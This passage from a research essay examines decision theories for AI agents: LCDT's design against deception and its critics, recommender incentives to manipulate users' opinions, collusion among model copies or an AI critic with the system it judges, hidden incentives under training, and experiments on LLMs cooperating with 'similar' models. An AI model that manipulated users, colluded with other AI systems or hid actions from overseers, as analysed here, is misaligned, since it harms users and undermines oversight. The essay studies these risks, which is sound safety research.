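which is highest at p = 62.5%. (Shimi and Hubinger mention one third, but that is the answer to the original driver puzzle, which has different payoffs.) The best policy thus involves some good behaviour in training for the sake of bad behaviour later. An LCDT agent sees no connection between its conduct in training and what the overseer does, so it always misbehaves.

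They intended this result. Hubinger explained in the comments on the post that LCDT is meant to produce an agent that is never deceptive, not one that is aligned. If the agent is going to do something terrible, such as deleting itself to free disk space, it will do so in training, where developers can see and correct the behavior.

### What the cuts cost

Shimi and Hubinger concede that an LCDT agent can't even ask a person to open a door. Asking works only by affecting the person's decision, and the agent's causal model omits that effect, so the agent is indifferent between asking and staying silent.

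The cuts also depend on which nodes someone has labelled as decisions, as the recommender from the incentive analysis shows. With the right slant, a calm feed earned clicks from 20% of users with mild opinions and 50% of users with strong ones. An angry feed with the right slant earned 10% and 40%, and only angry feeds made opinions strong. Suppose the recommender's prior gives a 50% chance that it will choose a calm feed and a 50% chance that it will choose an angry one.

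- If the modeller labels the user's new opinion as a decision, opinions are strong half the time whatever the recommender does. A calm feed is worth (20% + 50%) / 2 = 35% and an angry one (10% + 40%) / 2 = 25%, so the recommender serves calm feeds.
- If the modeller labels the click as the decision, the recommender expects (20% + 40%) / 2 = 30% from either feed. It has no reason to prefer the calm one.
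- If the modeller describes the user in such detail that no single part looks like an agent, the recommender cuts nothing and serves angry feeds as before.

Joe Collman, the most persistent critic in the discussion, argued that the agent's beliefs are incoherent. An agent considering burning someone's kite, for example, can predict that the kite will be gone, but it must keep its earlier beliefs about what the owner will do. It could end up 99% sure that the kite no longer exists and 80% sure that the owner is still flying it. Collman thought the problem was general, because nearly every act that affects the world also affects what other agents can do.

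Hubinger accepted the incoherence, which arises only while the agent is choosing. The agent can still learn from an accurate model in which its acts do influence people. Koen Holtman, who works on similar designs, replied that the model would still return a score for every act, but it would describe an owner who goes through the motions of flying an invisible kite. He agreed, however, that a strange model can produce bad decisions.

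We could also read the cuts as a limit on the agent's aims instead of a false belief. The agent then knows that it can affect people but gives no weight to gains from affecting their decisions. That makes the cuts less paradoxical, but it doesn't answer Collman's more practical complaint that the agent also gives no weight to losses of this kind. It would accept any amount of harm to other people's plans in return for a tiny gain elsewhere.

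Collman also found a loophole. Suppose a person is about to press button A or button B, and the agent secretly swaps the wires. The swap changes what the person's decision does but not the decision itself, so no cut prevents it. The reply was that the agent wouldn't try to hide the swap, since it thinks it can't change how people respond. Developers might then notice the swap in training.

Hubinger mainly defends LCDT as suited to a narrower job, in which the agent only has to output what a trusted adviser would say. He had in mind HCH, an imagined system of people who answer questions by consulting further simulated people. An agent that only imitates HCH doesn't need to influence anyone. Collman answered that an accurate simulation of people would contain agents, so the LCDT agent would misjudge how changes to its own simulation affect the result. Hubinger called this a real concern. It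 seems to me the most damaging objection, since it applies to the one use for which LCDT's defenders were willing to recommend it.

### The same cuts in an influence diagram

Holtman also translated LCDT into the language of causal influence diagrams, in a comment offered partly as a "community-bridging exercise". The translation uses two models. Model B describes, as accurately as possible, how the agent interacts with its surroundings. Model C is a copy of B without the links that LCDT cuts. The agent finds the best action in C, then performs it in the real world.

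Holtman calls such designs counterfactual planning, because the agent plans in a world that its designers know to be inaccurate. In the terms of the incentive papers, going from B to C removes an instrumental control incentive on other agents' future decisions. Shimi and Hubinger had already arrived at the same operation from decision theory, and Holtman thought that different terminology and examples had hidden the similarity.

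The translation shows gaps in the original definition. LCDT doesn't specify where B comes from, how to find the decision nodes in a model that a machine has learned, or what the agent's prior over its own act may take into account. The prior can affect which act the agent chooses. Holtman imagines a robot footballer that kicks better to the left, and a goalkeeper who has learned this from earlier shots. If the prior reflects the robot's habits, the goalkeeper in model C expects a shot to the left and runs that way, so the robot may do best by kicking right. Holtman considers this a mild form of deception, and would prevent it by giving the robot a random prior. Holtman's first version of the example left out the earlier shots. One of the post's authors pointed out that the goalkeeper's decision was then not downstream of the kick, so LCDT had no link to cut.

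How well LCDT works also depends heavily on where the reward comes from. If a person in the environment hands out the reward, an LCDT agent is indifferent between all its actions, which makes it useless. If a sensor measures the reward and people are only bystanders, the agent can do its job and loses much of its ability to exploit them. Holtman concluded that LCDT is a useful but imperfect safety measure, about as good as making an agent discount the future heavily.

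Holtman's own designs usually leave the physical world in the model unchanged and instead replace the software that the agent believes it is running. This avoids modelling a physically impossible world, because a computer can run different software.

### A recommender and its copies

All these methods cut only what follows from the decision D. An agent that chooses its decision rule R, or that treats its act as the output of a shared algorithm, can have an incentive that these cuts don't remove. Such an incentive might lead an AI critic to collude with the system it criticises. Ward, Everitt and colleagues point out that a critic using FDT can treat its rule as shaping the other system's behaviour, even if both optimise only for the present step.

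The following example is original and does not come from the literature. Copies of one recommender serve a long line of users, one user each. A copy can shift its user's opinions, which costs it 1, or leave them alone. A user with shifted opinions talks to the next user in line, who then clicks more. A copy therefore gains 10 if the previous copy shifted its user. Each copy maximises only its own clicks and doesn't know its place in the line. For a copy somewhere in the middle:

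- R = the recommender's decision rule, "shift" or "leave"
- Previous act = the act that follows from R in the previous copy
- D = the act that follows from R in this copy
- U = 10 if Previous act is "shift", minus 1 if D is "shift"

Let p be the probability that the previous copy shifted its user. Setting D doesn't change p, so

E[U | do(D = shift)] = 10p − 1

E[U | do(D = leave)] = 10p

Leaving the user alone is better by 1. The graphical criterion leads to the same conclusion. This user's opinions affect only the next copy's clicks, so they are not on any path from D to U, and the current copy has no control incentive on them.

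In a logical-causal graph, setting R changes both acts:

E[U | do(R = shift)] = 10 − 1 = 9

E[U | do(R = leave)] = 0

Shifting is now better by 9, and every user in the line ends up with shifted opinions. The first copy loses 1 because no copy came before it, but in a line of 100 the average gain per copy is still 8.9.

The copies needn't be exact. If the previous copy's act matches the output of this copy's algorithm with probability m, shifting is worth 10m − 1 and leaving is worth 10(1 − m). Shifting is better whenever m is above 55%. Successive versions of a product might be similar enough to meet that threshold.

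The incentive can disappear if each copy knows its place in the line. FDT sets its output for one observation at a time, so setting copy 7's output doesn't change copy 6's unless the graph has an arrow between their nodes. Without that arrow, copy 7 again loses 1 by shifting its user and gains nothing. An updateless agent that chose a policy before learning its place would still have every copy except the last shift its user.

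Whether the example needs logical dependence depends partly on how the copies' weights are stored. If all the copies read their weights from one shared file, that file is a physical common cause of their acts, and an updateless CDT agent that considers the effect of changing that file also finds the incentive. If each copy has its own file, changing one doesn't affect the others, and only a logical-causal graph contains the extra arrow.

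| Change to the design | Agent sets D | Agent sets R in a logical-causal graph |
|---|---|---|
| None | leave, by 1 | shift, by 9 |
| Path-specific objective on this copy's own user | leave, by 1 | shift, by 9 |
| LCDT's cuts after D | leave, by 1 | shift, by 9 |
| Score each copy as if the previous user had been left alone | leave, by 1 | leave, by 1 |
| Keep users from influencing one another | leave, by 1 | leave, by 1 |

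The path-specific objective and LCDT's cuts fail in the right-hand column because they remove links only on paths that lead out of D, while the gain of 10 comes from R through the previous copy's act and the previous user. Cutting the physical link where that route reaches the reward does remove the incentive. To do this, the designer would have to treat the *previous* user's opinions as delicate too, although nothing in the physical graph suggests that this copy could affect them.

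An LCDT agent could also assume that R has no effect on other copies. Then p is fixed again, and leaving is better by 1. But ignoring all logical dependence on other agents removes what distinguishes FDT from CDT, so this assumption amounts to choosing a different decision theory.

A commenter on the LCDT post described a case in which even CDT doesn't protect an agent from manipulation. An adversary runs 1,000 simulations of the agent and uses a program too simple to count as an agent to reward each one for a particular act. If the real agent can't tell whether it is a simulation, it may put the chance that it is one at 1,000 in 1,001. It then has an ordinary causal reason to do what the adversary wants. LCDT doesn't cut any causal links here, because the path from the act to the reward doesn't pass through another agent's decision.

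### Hidden incentives in training

These calculations assume that an agent evaluates its options by an explicit formula, which few trained systems do. Experiments suggest that training can produce the same behaviour anyway. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied systems that can improve their scores by changing the data they later receive, for example by making users more predictable. They call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as if it weren't there, and asked which training methods reveal it.

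One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current round's reward by 1/2 and raises the next round's by 1. This is the copied recommender problem with smaller payoffs and "cooperate" in place of "shift". Krueger and colleagues trained the agents to maximise only the present reward, so an agent that works as intended should defect.

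Under ordinary training, agents almost always defected. The result changed when the experimenters added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Learners that happened to cooperate did better over time, so they were copied more often. With large populations and frequent replacement, agents often cooperated, even though the reward was the same.

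In a second test, models predicted two random numbers that each average zero. Guessing above 0.5 for one made the other perfectly predictable in the next round. This added at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round but reduced the error in the next. Models again did not learn to do this under ordinary training, but often did under population-based training with large populations.

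Selection operates over a longer time horizon than the learners do, which partly explains the cooperation. But agents cooperated even when selection took place after every step, so Krueger and colleagues looked for another cause. They tried Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each act from past rewards, with no selection and no weight on future rewards. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time.

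They attribute this to a correlation. An agent that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago, and so tends to find a good reward waiting. Some illustrative numbers show how strong the effect can be. Suppose the agent spends half its time in a cooperative phase and half in a defecting one, and does the opposite of its current habit 5% of the time. When it cooperates, it also cooperated in the previous round with probability 90.5%. The average rewards in its records are then

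Cooperate: 90.5% × 0 + 9.5% × (−1) ≈ −0.10

Defect: 9.5% × 1/2 + 90.5% × (−1/2) ≈ −0.41

and cooperating looks better. With equal weight on both rows of the table, the averages would be −0.5 for cooperating and 0 for defecting.

This agent estimates E[U | D = d] from its own history, so it behaves like an EDT agent. Population-based training instead rewards whole rules, which is closer to choosing R. Neither requires the agent to have a concept of logical dependence. So rewarding an agent only for the present step doesn't guarantee that it will ignore its effects on later steps.

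Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another learner receives the benefits of its cooperation. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen in ordinary training, though cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and selection after every step. Context swapping works because the learners compete and differ. Moving identical copies of the recommender between lines of users would change nothing, since each copy would still follow one that runs the same rule.

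They also simulated a news recommender whose users become more interested in whatever topics they see. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, it produced extra change only in those that were right more than 60% of the time, which suggests that less accurate ones couldn't exploit their influence on users. Context swapping didn't reduce the extra change.

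Farquhar and colleagues later tried path-specific objectives in the same simulation, with ten types of user and ten types of article. They now selected recommenders by scoring each one as if users' preferences had developed without its influence. All three methods they tested for estimating those preferences slowed the drift without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. But preferences still drifted, and they drifted somewhat even when the recommender chose articles at random, because this simulated population isn't stable in the sense the method requires.

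Both sets of experiments build the effect on users into the simulation, so they are evidence about which training methods exploit such an effect, not about how easily a recommender could change real people's opinions. Ward, Everitt and colleagues write that it is unclear whether current systems are manipulative.

Short-sighted training has since become a method itself. Filan (2025) interviewed David Lindner of Google DeepMind about MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), whose first author is Farquhar. MONA aims to stop systems from gaming their rewards through multi-step plans. The system optimises over a short horizon, and approval that takes the longer term into account supplies the foresight. Krueger and colleagues' results suggest that this could fail if developers train many such systems and keep the ones with the best long-run results, because that selection could favour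 the multi-step strategies the training was meant to exclude.

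## Agents that predict their own choices

An agent that treats its choice as evidence of what a predictor or a twin will do needs beliefs about that choice before making it. Influence diagrams leave out probabilities for the agent's own choice, while mechanised graphs include them. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether a deliberating agent can have such probabilities.

### Probabilities for one's own acts

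Wolfgang Spohn wrote in 1977 that it was absurd for people to assign probabilities to things under their own control. Isaac Levi later defended the same view with the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek goes through the arguments for this view and rejects them all.

Spohn argues that such probabilities are useless. A person choosing a wine compares how much she would enjoy each one, and the chance that she will order it never enters the comparison. Hájek answers that some decision theories do use these probabilities. On the usual definition, E[U | D = d] divides by the probability of d, so EDT can't do without them. CDT needs them too when the act is correlated with something the agent cares about. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that thinks it is 70% likely to take one box should think box B is full with probability

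70% × 99% + 30% × 1% = 69.6%

If it may not have the first number, it is hard to see how it could have the last. Hájek makes the same point about someone who is sure that their twin will make the same choice as them. That person can't estimate the twin's choice without estimating their own.

Spohn also argues from betting. Suppose red wine is worth 10 to a diner and white is worth 12. She will accept any bet on "I order red" that brings a profit of more than 2, and then order red, whether the bet costs 3 and returns 6 or costs 300 and returns 303. Accepting the first bet would normally suggest a probability of at least 50%, and accepting the second at least 99%, so we can't infer from her bets how likely she thought red was. Hájek replies that this is a problem with using bets to measure beliefs. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but a million-dollar bet on it would keep him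 awake.

In a subtler argument, Levi claims that an agent certain it will choose rationally must rule out every option it judges inferior. Only the best options then seem possible to it, so the principles of rational choice have nothing left to exclude. Hájek objects that a rational agent can doubt its own rationality. Even an agent without such doubts may not yet have worked out which option is best, and until it has, the others remain possible. This second reply seems decisive for any agent with limited computing power, and an agent that saw every consequence at once would not need to deliberate.

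Huw Price has moved to a weaker position, which he presented at a 2015 conference on self-prediction in Cambridge. He suggests that an agent may have probabilities for its options but should not use them to guide its decision. An intervention on D has nearly this effect, because CDT's formula overrides the mechanised graph's distribution over D when it compares acts. The distribution can still influence the decision indirectly, through the agent's beliefs about what others have predicted.

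### The five-and-ten problem

Beliefs about one's own choice can do damage when they do guide the decision. The clearest example comes from proof-based decision theory, in which an agent works out what follows from "my algorithm returns a". Suppose an agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note. It knows the payoffs and its own source code, which runs as follows:

1. Search, up to some large limit, for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the $5 I get $x, and if I take the $10 I get $y".
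2. If the search finds a proof with x greater than y, take the $5.
3. Otherwise, take the $10.

The agent takes the $5, even though its rule looks safe because it takes the smaller note only if it has a proof that doing so is better. Let S be the sentence "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0".

1. Suppose that S has a proof within the limit. The search finds it, and the agent takes the $5.
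2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well. In ordinary logic, an "if" sentence with a false "if" clause is true whatever comes after it.
4. So if S has a proof, S is true. The agent's formal system can establish this, because the argument uses only the agent's code and the payoffs.
5. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, says that a system that proves "if S has a proof, then S is true" also proves S.
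6. So S has a proof. If the limit is large enough, the search finds it, and the agent takes the $5.

Everything the agent proves is true. Its mistake is to read "if I take the $10 I get $0" as a description of what taking the $10 would bring, when the sentence is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10. Schwarz's objection that a false mathematical premise implies everything has a practical consequence here, because the agent ends up with $5 less than it could have had.

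A causal graph removes the difficulty. It contains the equation U = value of the note taken, so do(D = $10) gives $10 whatever the agent actually does. CDT and FDT agree here because nobody predicts the agent. But this solution depends on where the equation comes from. If the agent had to derive the graph by proving theorems about its own behaviour, it could derive S as easily as the truth.

Agents that use probabilities face a milder version of the problem. An agent that is certain it will take the $5 assigns zero probability to taking the $10, so E[U | D = $10] is undefined. One way to fix the proof-searching agent is to add a clause that makes it take any action it proves it won't take. The argument above then fails at its first step, because the formal system can't rule out that the new clause will take effect. Agents that learn from experience can get a similar benefit by occasionally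 acting at random.

### Predictions that make themselves true

An agent can also give every option some probability, make no logical error, and still talk itself into the worse outcome. A game from 2021 shows how. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, have an agent choose between a and b against an opponent who draws its choice from the same policy. Each player gets 2 if both pick a, 1 if both pick b, and nothing if they differ. Let p be the probability with which the agent expects itself, and therefore its opponent, to pick a:

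E[U | do(D = a)] = 2p

E[U | do(D = b)] = 1 − p

Option a is better if p is above 1/3, and option b is better if p is below 1/3. Three predictions are therefore consistent with the choice they lead to: p = 0, p = 1/3, and p = 1. At p = 1/3, the options are equally good, so the agent has no reason to change the mixture.

Which one the agent reaches depends on its starting probability. In Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation, which Hájek offers as evidence that these probabilities are useful, an agent repeatedly raises its probability for options that look better than its present mixture. If p starts at 40%, the agent expects 0.8 from a and 0.6 from b, so p climbs towards 1. If p starts at 30%, it expects 0.6 from a and 0.7 from b, so p falls towards 0. The second agent gets 1 instead of 2, but never sees evidence against its prediction, because the prediction was correct.

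A causal graph can represent this process if it separates the steps in time. The agent's current prediction affects its rule, and its rule affects its next prediction. The graph then shows that anyone who can set the first prediction at 40% instead of 30% controls the outcome. Without the time steps, the arrows form a loop with three solutions, and the graph doesn't determine which one occurs. So the graph shows how a prediction becomes self-fulfilling, but not which prediction an agent will start with.

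An agent that sets R escapes the trap, provided the graph has an arrow from R to the opponent's act. A rule of picking a with probability p is worth

E[U | do(R = p)] = 2p² + (1 − p)²

which is 2 at p = 1, 1 at p = 0 and 2/3 at p = 1/3. The agent picks a, whatever it expected of itself beforehand.

Other predictions are self-defeating. In the Death in Damascus puzzle, Death has predicted whether a traveller will stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo, and waits in the predicted city. Whichever city the traveller expects to choose, they have reason to choose the other. Only a traveller who expects to choose each city with 50% probability has no reason to change plans.

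### Learning when the world responds to the policy

Bell and colleagues study what happens when a reinforcement learning agent faces such problems without any theory of them. They define a Newcomblike decision process, in which rewards and transitions depend on the agent's policy as well as its acts. In one of their examples, the maker of a self-driving car tests a careful driving style by choosing at random each morning between careful and aggressive. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using that day, so the test measures the effect of the act D. If the maker then sells only careful cars, other drivers learn that they can cut in front of these cars, and journeys take longer than the test suggested because of this effect of the rule R.

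The agents they study estimate the value of each act from experience and increasingly choose whichever act has the highest estimate. A policy is *ratifiable* if every act it ever takes is the best act given that the agent has that policy. In the notation of the mechanised graph, every such act d must maximise

E[U | do(D = d), R = the policy]

In Newcomb's problem, Bell and colleagues put 10 in the opaque box if the predictor expects one-boxing, and 5 in the other box. The predictor expects one-boxing with probability p, which is also the probability that the policy one-boxes. The expected payoff is then 10p for taking only the opaque box and 10p + 5 for taking both. Taking both is therefore the only ratifiable policy, and it earns 5, although always taking only the opaque box would earn 10.

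Their main theorem is that if such an agent's policy converges, and its estimates become accurate for every act, then the policy it converges to is ratifiable. The agent can't learn to take one box, however long it trains, because whenever it explores, it finds that the second box adds 5. The mechanised graph helps explain this result by showing that the agent compares acts with R held fixed, while the size of the reward depends mostly on R.

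The theorem has two limits that matter in practice. First, an agent that stops exploring needs accurate estimates only for the acts it still takes, so it can get stuck on any policy that always takes the same act, including one-boxing. Second, the predictor in this version knows the agent's probabilities but not the outcome of its random exploration. If she could predict each act with a fixed accuracy, this would be an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and the agent would learn to take one box.

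In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, some Q-learning agents kept cooperating with their past selves even though defecting was the only ratifiable policy. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only to agents with accurate estimates. These agents' estimates were probably inaccurate because their records mixed cooperative phases with defecting ones.

Bell and colleagues also prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy, but an agent may not find it. One common kind of agent almost always takes the act that looks best and explores with a small probability that shrinks over time. It can't settle on a policy in Death in Damascus, because it never mixes the two cities equally. Another kind, the softmax agent, chooses better-looking acts more often, by a margin that grows as a "temperature" falls. Bell and colleagues tested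 it on a version in which a traveller who meets Death in Aleppo still gets 5, while escaping is worth 10. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3. Over 20,000 runs of 5,000 rounds at most settings, agents reliably found this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough.

In other games, even slow cooling fails. Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three acts in which the only ratifiable policy is an equal mixture. A softmax agent near that mixture learns to move away from it, and they prove that the agent almost surely never settles. They also test a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 1, a loss scores −10, and the opponent plays each move as often as the agent does. Agents in this game swung between moves in ever longer cycles. Bell and colleagues suspect that these agents never settle either, but haven't proved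 it.

An alternative is to assign values to whole policies. Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026) built an agent that does this in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory for agents whose hypotheses can't include a complete description of the world, partly because the world contains the agent. When such an agent has no basis for assigning probabilities, it keeps a set of possibilities and chooses the policy with the best worst case.

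In the Newcomb test, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The predictor reads the agent's policy and predicts its choice with a given accuracy. At 90% accuracy, always taking one box earns an average of $9 and always taking both earns $2. The two policies earn the same average at 55% accuracy, and the agent correctly switched from taking both boxes to taking one at that point.

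This is weaker evidence for infra-Bayesianism than it seems. Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs, the accuracy and the way the prediction depends on its policy, so it had nothing to learn and no unknown worst case to guard against. It took one box because it compared policies, which an updateless EDT or CDT agent with the same information would also do. They didn't run EDT or CDT agents, and the test couldn't have distinguished the reasons for one-boxing, so it doesn't support their claim that their agent one-boxes for the right reason and an EDT agent for the wrong one.

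The worst-case rule matters in the other experiments. In one, an agent chooses between two arms that give a reward of 1 with probability 30% and 70%. In risky worlds, the 70% arm occasionally loses 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky but an ordinary Bayesian agent initially believed that 1% were, its median loss relative to the best policy was about 610, compared with 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent that started with the correct figure did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led it to lose 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a well-informed Bayesian agent.

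### Agents whose world model includes themselves

Infra-Bayesian agents do not need an accurate model of a world that contains them, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* sets out conditions under which an agent can have one. Its embedded Bayesian agents consider hypotheses about whole universes. Each hypothesis specifies both how the agent will act and what it will observe. After every step, the agent updates on its own action just as it does on its observations. An action can therefore change the agent's beliefs about other agents even if it has no effect on those agents.

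The paper's main example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each agent cares only about the current round. Each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each agent starts with some probability that its opponent is an exact copy, and otherwise treats the opponent's policy as an independent draw. With these payoffs, cooperating is better if the agent thinks its opponent is more likely than not to be a copy.

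Suppose, for illustration, that the initial probability of a copy is 20%. Suppose also that a randomly drawn policy that meets only defection will defect throughout the first round with probability 50%, the first two with probability 30%, and the first three with probability 20%. Both agents begin by defecting. After three rounds, the two hypotheses have the weights

Copy: 20% × 20% = 4%

Independent: 80% × 20% × 20% = 3.2%

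because an independent opponent would have had to match the agent by chance. The probability of a copy is now 4 / 7.2 = 56%, and both agents cooperate from the fourth round on. If the initial probability of a copy is too low, they defect forever.

These results depend on the *grain of truth* condition, which requires the agent to give a probability above zero to the universe it actually lives in. This is hard to satisfy because that universe includes the agent's own policy, which the agent computes from its list of hypotheses. Adding a missing policy to the list may change the agent's best policy, and the new one may be missing too. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, considers every computable environment but is not itself computable, so a world that contains a second AIXI is not on its list. The paper avoids this problem with reflective oracles, which answer questions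 about programs that can consult the same oracle, and with a new construction for predictors that reason about programs that use the same predictor. Both are mathematical idealisations that nobody could run in full.

A second condition is that the agent's model gives every possible act and observation a probability above zero. This lets the agent condition on acts it doesn't expect to take, which was the difficulty in the probabilistic version of the five-and-ten problem.

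The paper proves that, under both conditions, agents playing a repeated game in which everyone sees every move approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium*. In this equilibrium, each agent plays the best response to its own beliefs, and those beliefs predict the course of play almost perfectly. In the example, the agents may settle into permanent cooperation or permanent defection, depending on the initial probabilities, so the theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation.

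It also does not show that agents are right about what would have happened if they had acted differently. An ordinary Bayesian agent that must also learn what its rewards are may believe that any change of policy would be disastrous, and so never try one and never find out. This resembles the five-and-ten problem, except that the agent is held back by a lack of experience rather than a misleading proof. The guarantee for embedded agents that must learn their rewards is also only subjective.

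A stronger kind of equilibrium evaluates such deviations by a standard that all the agents share. In the paper, this requires a probability distribution over the ways the agents' policies might depend on one another. Someone has to supply that distribution from outside, as they do the graph in FDT.

The paper gives two reasons for making its agents evidential instead of causal. Conditioning allows similar agents to cooperate, and current AI models learn conditional probabilities, which don't easily support interventions. A footnote sets FDT aside because it is hard to formalise for sequences of decisions and far from how current models work. These are practical reasons, not an argument that FDT gives bad advice. The choice fits MacDermott and colleagues' view that evidential reasoning can stand in for FDT, but their view concerns an agent that conditions on its whole rule before observing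 anything. The embedded agent conditions on its next act and everything it has seen, so in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem it would take both boxes if it saw that the larger prize was there.

It also inherits EDT's problem with confounding. The paper uses "functional similarity" to mean how closely an agent's beliefs connect its own policy with its environment, but concedes that the connection could come from something other than similarity.

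### A predictor who has to run the agent

In *When to take one box, when to take two*, Neal concludes that CDT itself recommends taking one box when the predictor is almost perfectly accurate. He thinks a predictor could be that accurate only by simulating the participant's thoughts. He reasons that if a mind consists in what it does and not in what it is made of, the simulation is conscious and can't tell that it is a simulation. Anyone deliberating about the boxes may therefore be the simulation, as in Cooper and colleagues' calculation.

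Neal demands so much of the predictor because of his conditions for a proper Newcomb problem. Participants must have ample time to think after she fills the boxes, and nothing they notice about their own deliberation may change how accurate they expect her to be, given their choice. If she had detected only an initial leaning towards one box, a participant who noticed that leaning and then reconsidered would know more than she did, and the final choice would be poor evidence of her prediction. A simulation can avoid this problem by following the deliberation to its end.

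Neal regards simulating human thought as beyond present technology, but anyone with a program and its inputs can run it. His argument therefore applies more readily to AI systems than to the people he mostly has in mind. But the argument is also easier to avoid with AI systems, because a predictor can sometimes prove what a program will return without running it, for example when the program's last line always outputs "one box". If no copy of the agent deliberates, the agent has no reason to think it might be a copy. A CDT agent that knows the predictor works this way, and that its own code is already fixed, will take both boxes when it sets D.

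The argument also doesn't extend to every case of similar agents. Neal holds that CDT is right to recommend defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, where the embedded agents learned to cooperate. Each twin is a real player, not a simulation that decides what the agent will receive in another room, so being unsure which twin it is gives a CDT agent no new reason to cooperate.

The mechanised graph can represent Neal's predictor with ordinary arrows from the simulated act to the prediction and from the prediction to the money. The twins case still requires either a logical arrow or an agent that reasons from correlation.

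### Whether language models cooperate with similar models

Language models are already in something like the twins' position, because many deployed agents run on the same few models. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested how they respond. Nine models played a single-round prisoner's dilemma after being told how similar their opponent was to them, on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The study collected ten decisions for every score and compared these with decisions by models that were told nothing about similarity.

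Without a score, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected essentially every time. The scores changed this for most of them:

| Models | Response to a rising similarity score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | no cooperation at 0%, full cooperation from somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | cooperation peaks at 70% of decisions when the score is 80%, then falls to zero |
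| GPT 5.4 mini | defects at every score |
| GPT-4o | mixes both acts at every score, cooperating slightly more as the score rises |

The models' written reasoning suggests that they mostly pursued their own payoffs, and it rarely showed concern for the joint result. The argument that similar players would reach the same conclusion became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of cases. GPT 5.4 mini tended to reason like a CDT agent, treating its opponent's move as something it couldn't affect, even at a score of 100%. Many of the other models interpreted the score as the probability that the opponent would make the same move.

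Kundu and colleagues turn this reading into a solution concept, the *similarity equilibrium*. An agent that considers changing its strategy assumes that the other will make the same change with probability b and otherwise stay put. With the payoffs from the embedded agents' game, an agent that abandons mutual cooperation expects

b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b

which is below the 2 it already has whenever b is above 50%. At b = 0 the definition reduces to the ordinary Nash equilibrium, and at b = 1 the players choose whatever is best for all of them if they all do it.

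These results do not show that the models recognise models like themselves. In the main experiment, the similarity score was just a number in the prompt. When Kundu and colleagues computed scores from the models' answers to real benchmarks, the choice of benchmark made little difference, and Gemini and Claude responded even to scores based on random noise. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Some models cooperated much less when the prompt described the same quantity as a difference instead of a similarity. Models that read each other's reasoning and judged the similarity themselves cooperated more consistently, but they systematically rated each other as highly similar.

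The samples were small. Several of the nine models were compact versions of larger ones, and stronger models may behave differently. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, in which more capable models had attitudes more favourable to EDT. They also cite work in which cooperation depended on whether a model expected its opponent to reason in the same way, not on whether the two were the same model.

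If models cooperate because of a reported score, anyone who can write to their prompts can make them cooperate, even when their overseers rely on them to defect. The combined graph helps specify what a trustworthy score would have to measure, which is shared reasoning about the decision at hand. A high rate of agreement, like that of the two programs that agreed on 950 of 1,000 test questions, can arise without such reasoning. An experimenter could test for shared reasoning by changing one consideration in the dilemma, such as the payoff for defecting alone, and seeing whether both models change their choices at the same point.

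## Where the two research groups have met and why it happens rarely

An experimenter who wanted to test whether two models share their reasoning would need a causal graph of the dilemma and a theory of when one computation depends on another. The Causal Incentives Working Group knows about causal graphs, and logical decision theorists have thought most about dependence between computations, but the two groups have written little together. MacDermott and colleagues' mechanised graphs are the main attempt to combine the two approaches, and Holtman offered the translation of LCDT into influence diagrams as a "community-bridging exercise". The groups do share some tools and a few collaborators, and their contact began long before the working group was formed.

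### Arguments on LessWrong

Logical decision theorists adopted Pearl's methods ten years before the working group started. Salamon's *Decision theory* was the third post in a series on what people compute when they think about what they "could" do and what "would" follow. It discusses the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about a piece of butter that was eaten yesterday without ever being heated. We want to say that the butter would have melted if it had been heated to 150°F. But if every sentence with a false "if" clause is true, then it is equally true that the butter would not have melted. The same loophole costs the agent $5 in the five-and-ten problem. Salamon thought Pearl's graphs were perhaps the best way to give such sentences a definite meaning.

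Logical decision theorists' own readers were among the first to object to the logical arrows, and did so straight away. One compared the idea of a "platonic computation" that controls several physical bodies to phlogiston, the substance chemists once believed burning things released. Dai replied that UDT used the idea and seemed to work, at least on toy problems. Another reader wanted to drop the abstract object and relate the processes in the two heads directly, through physics.

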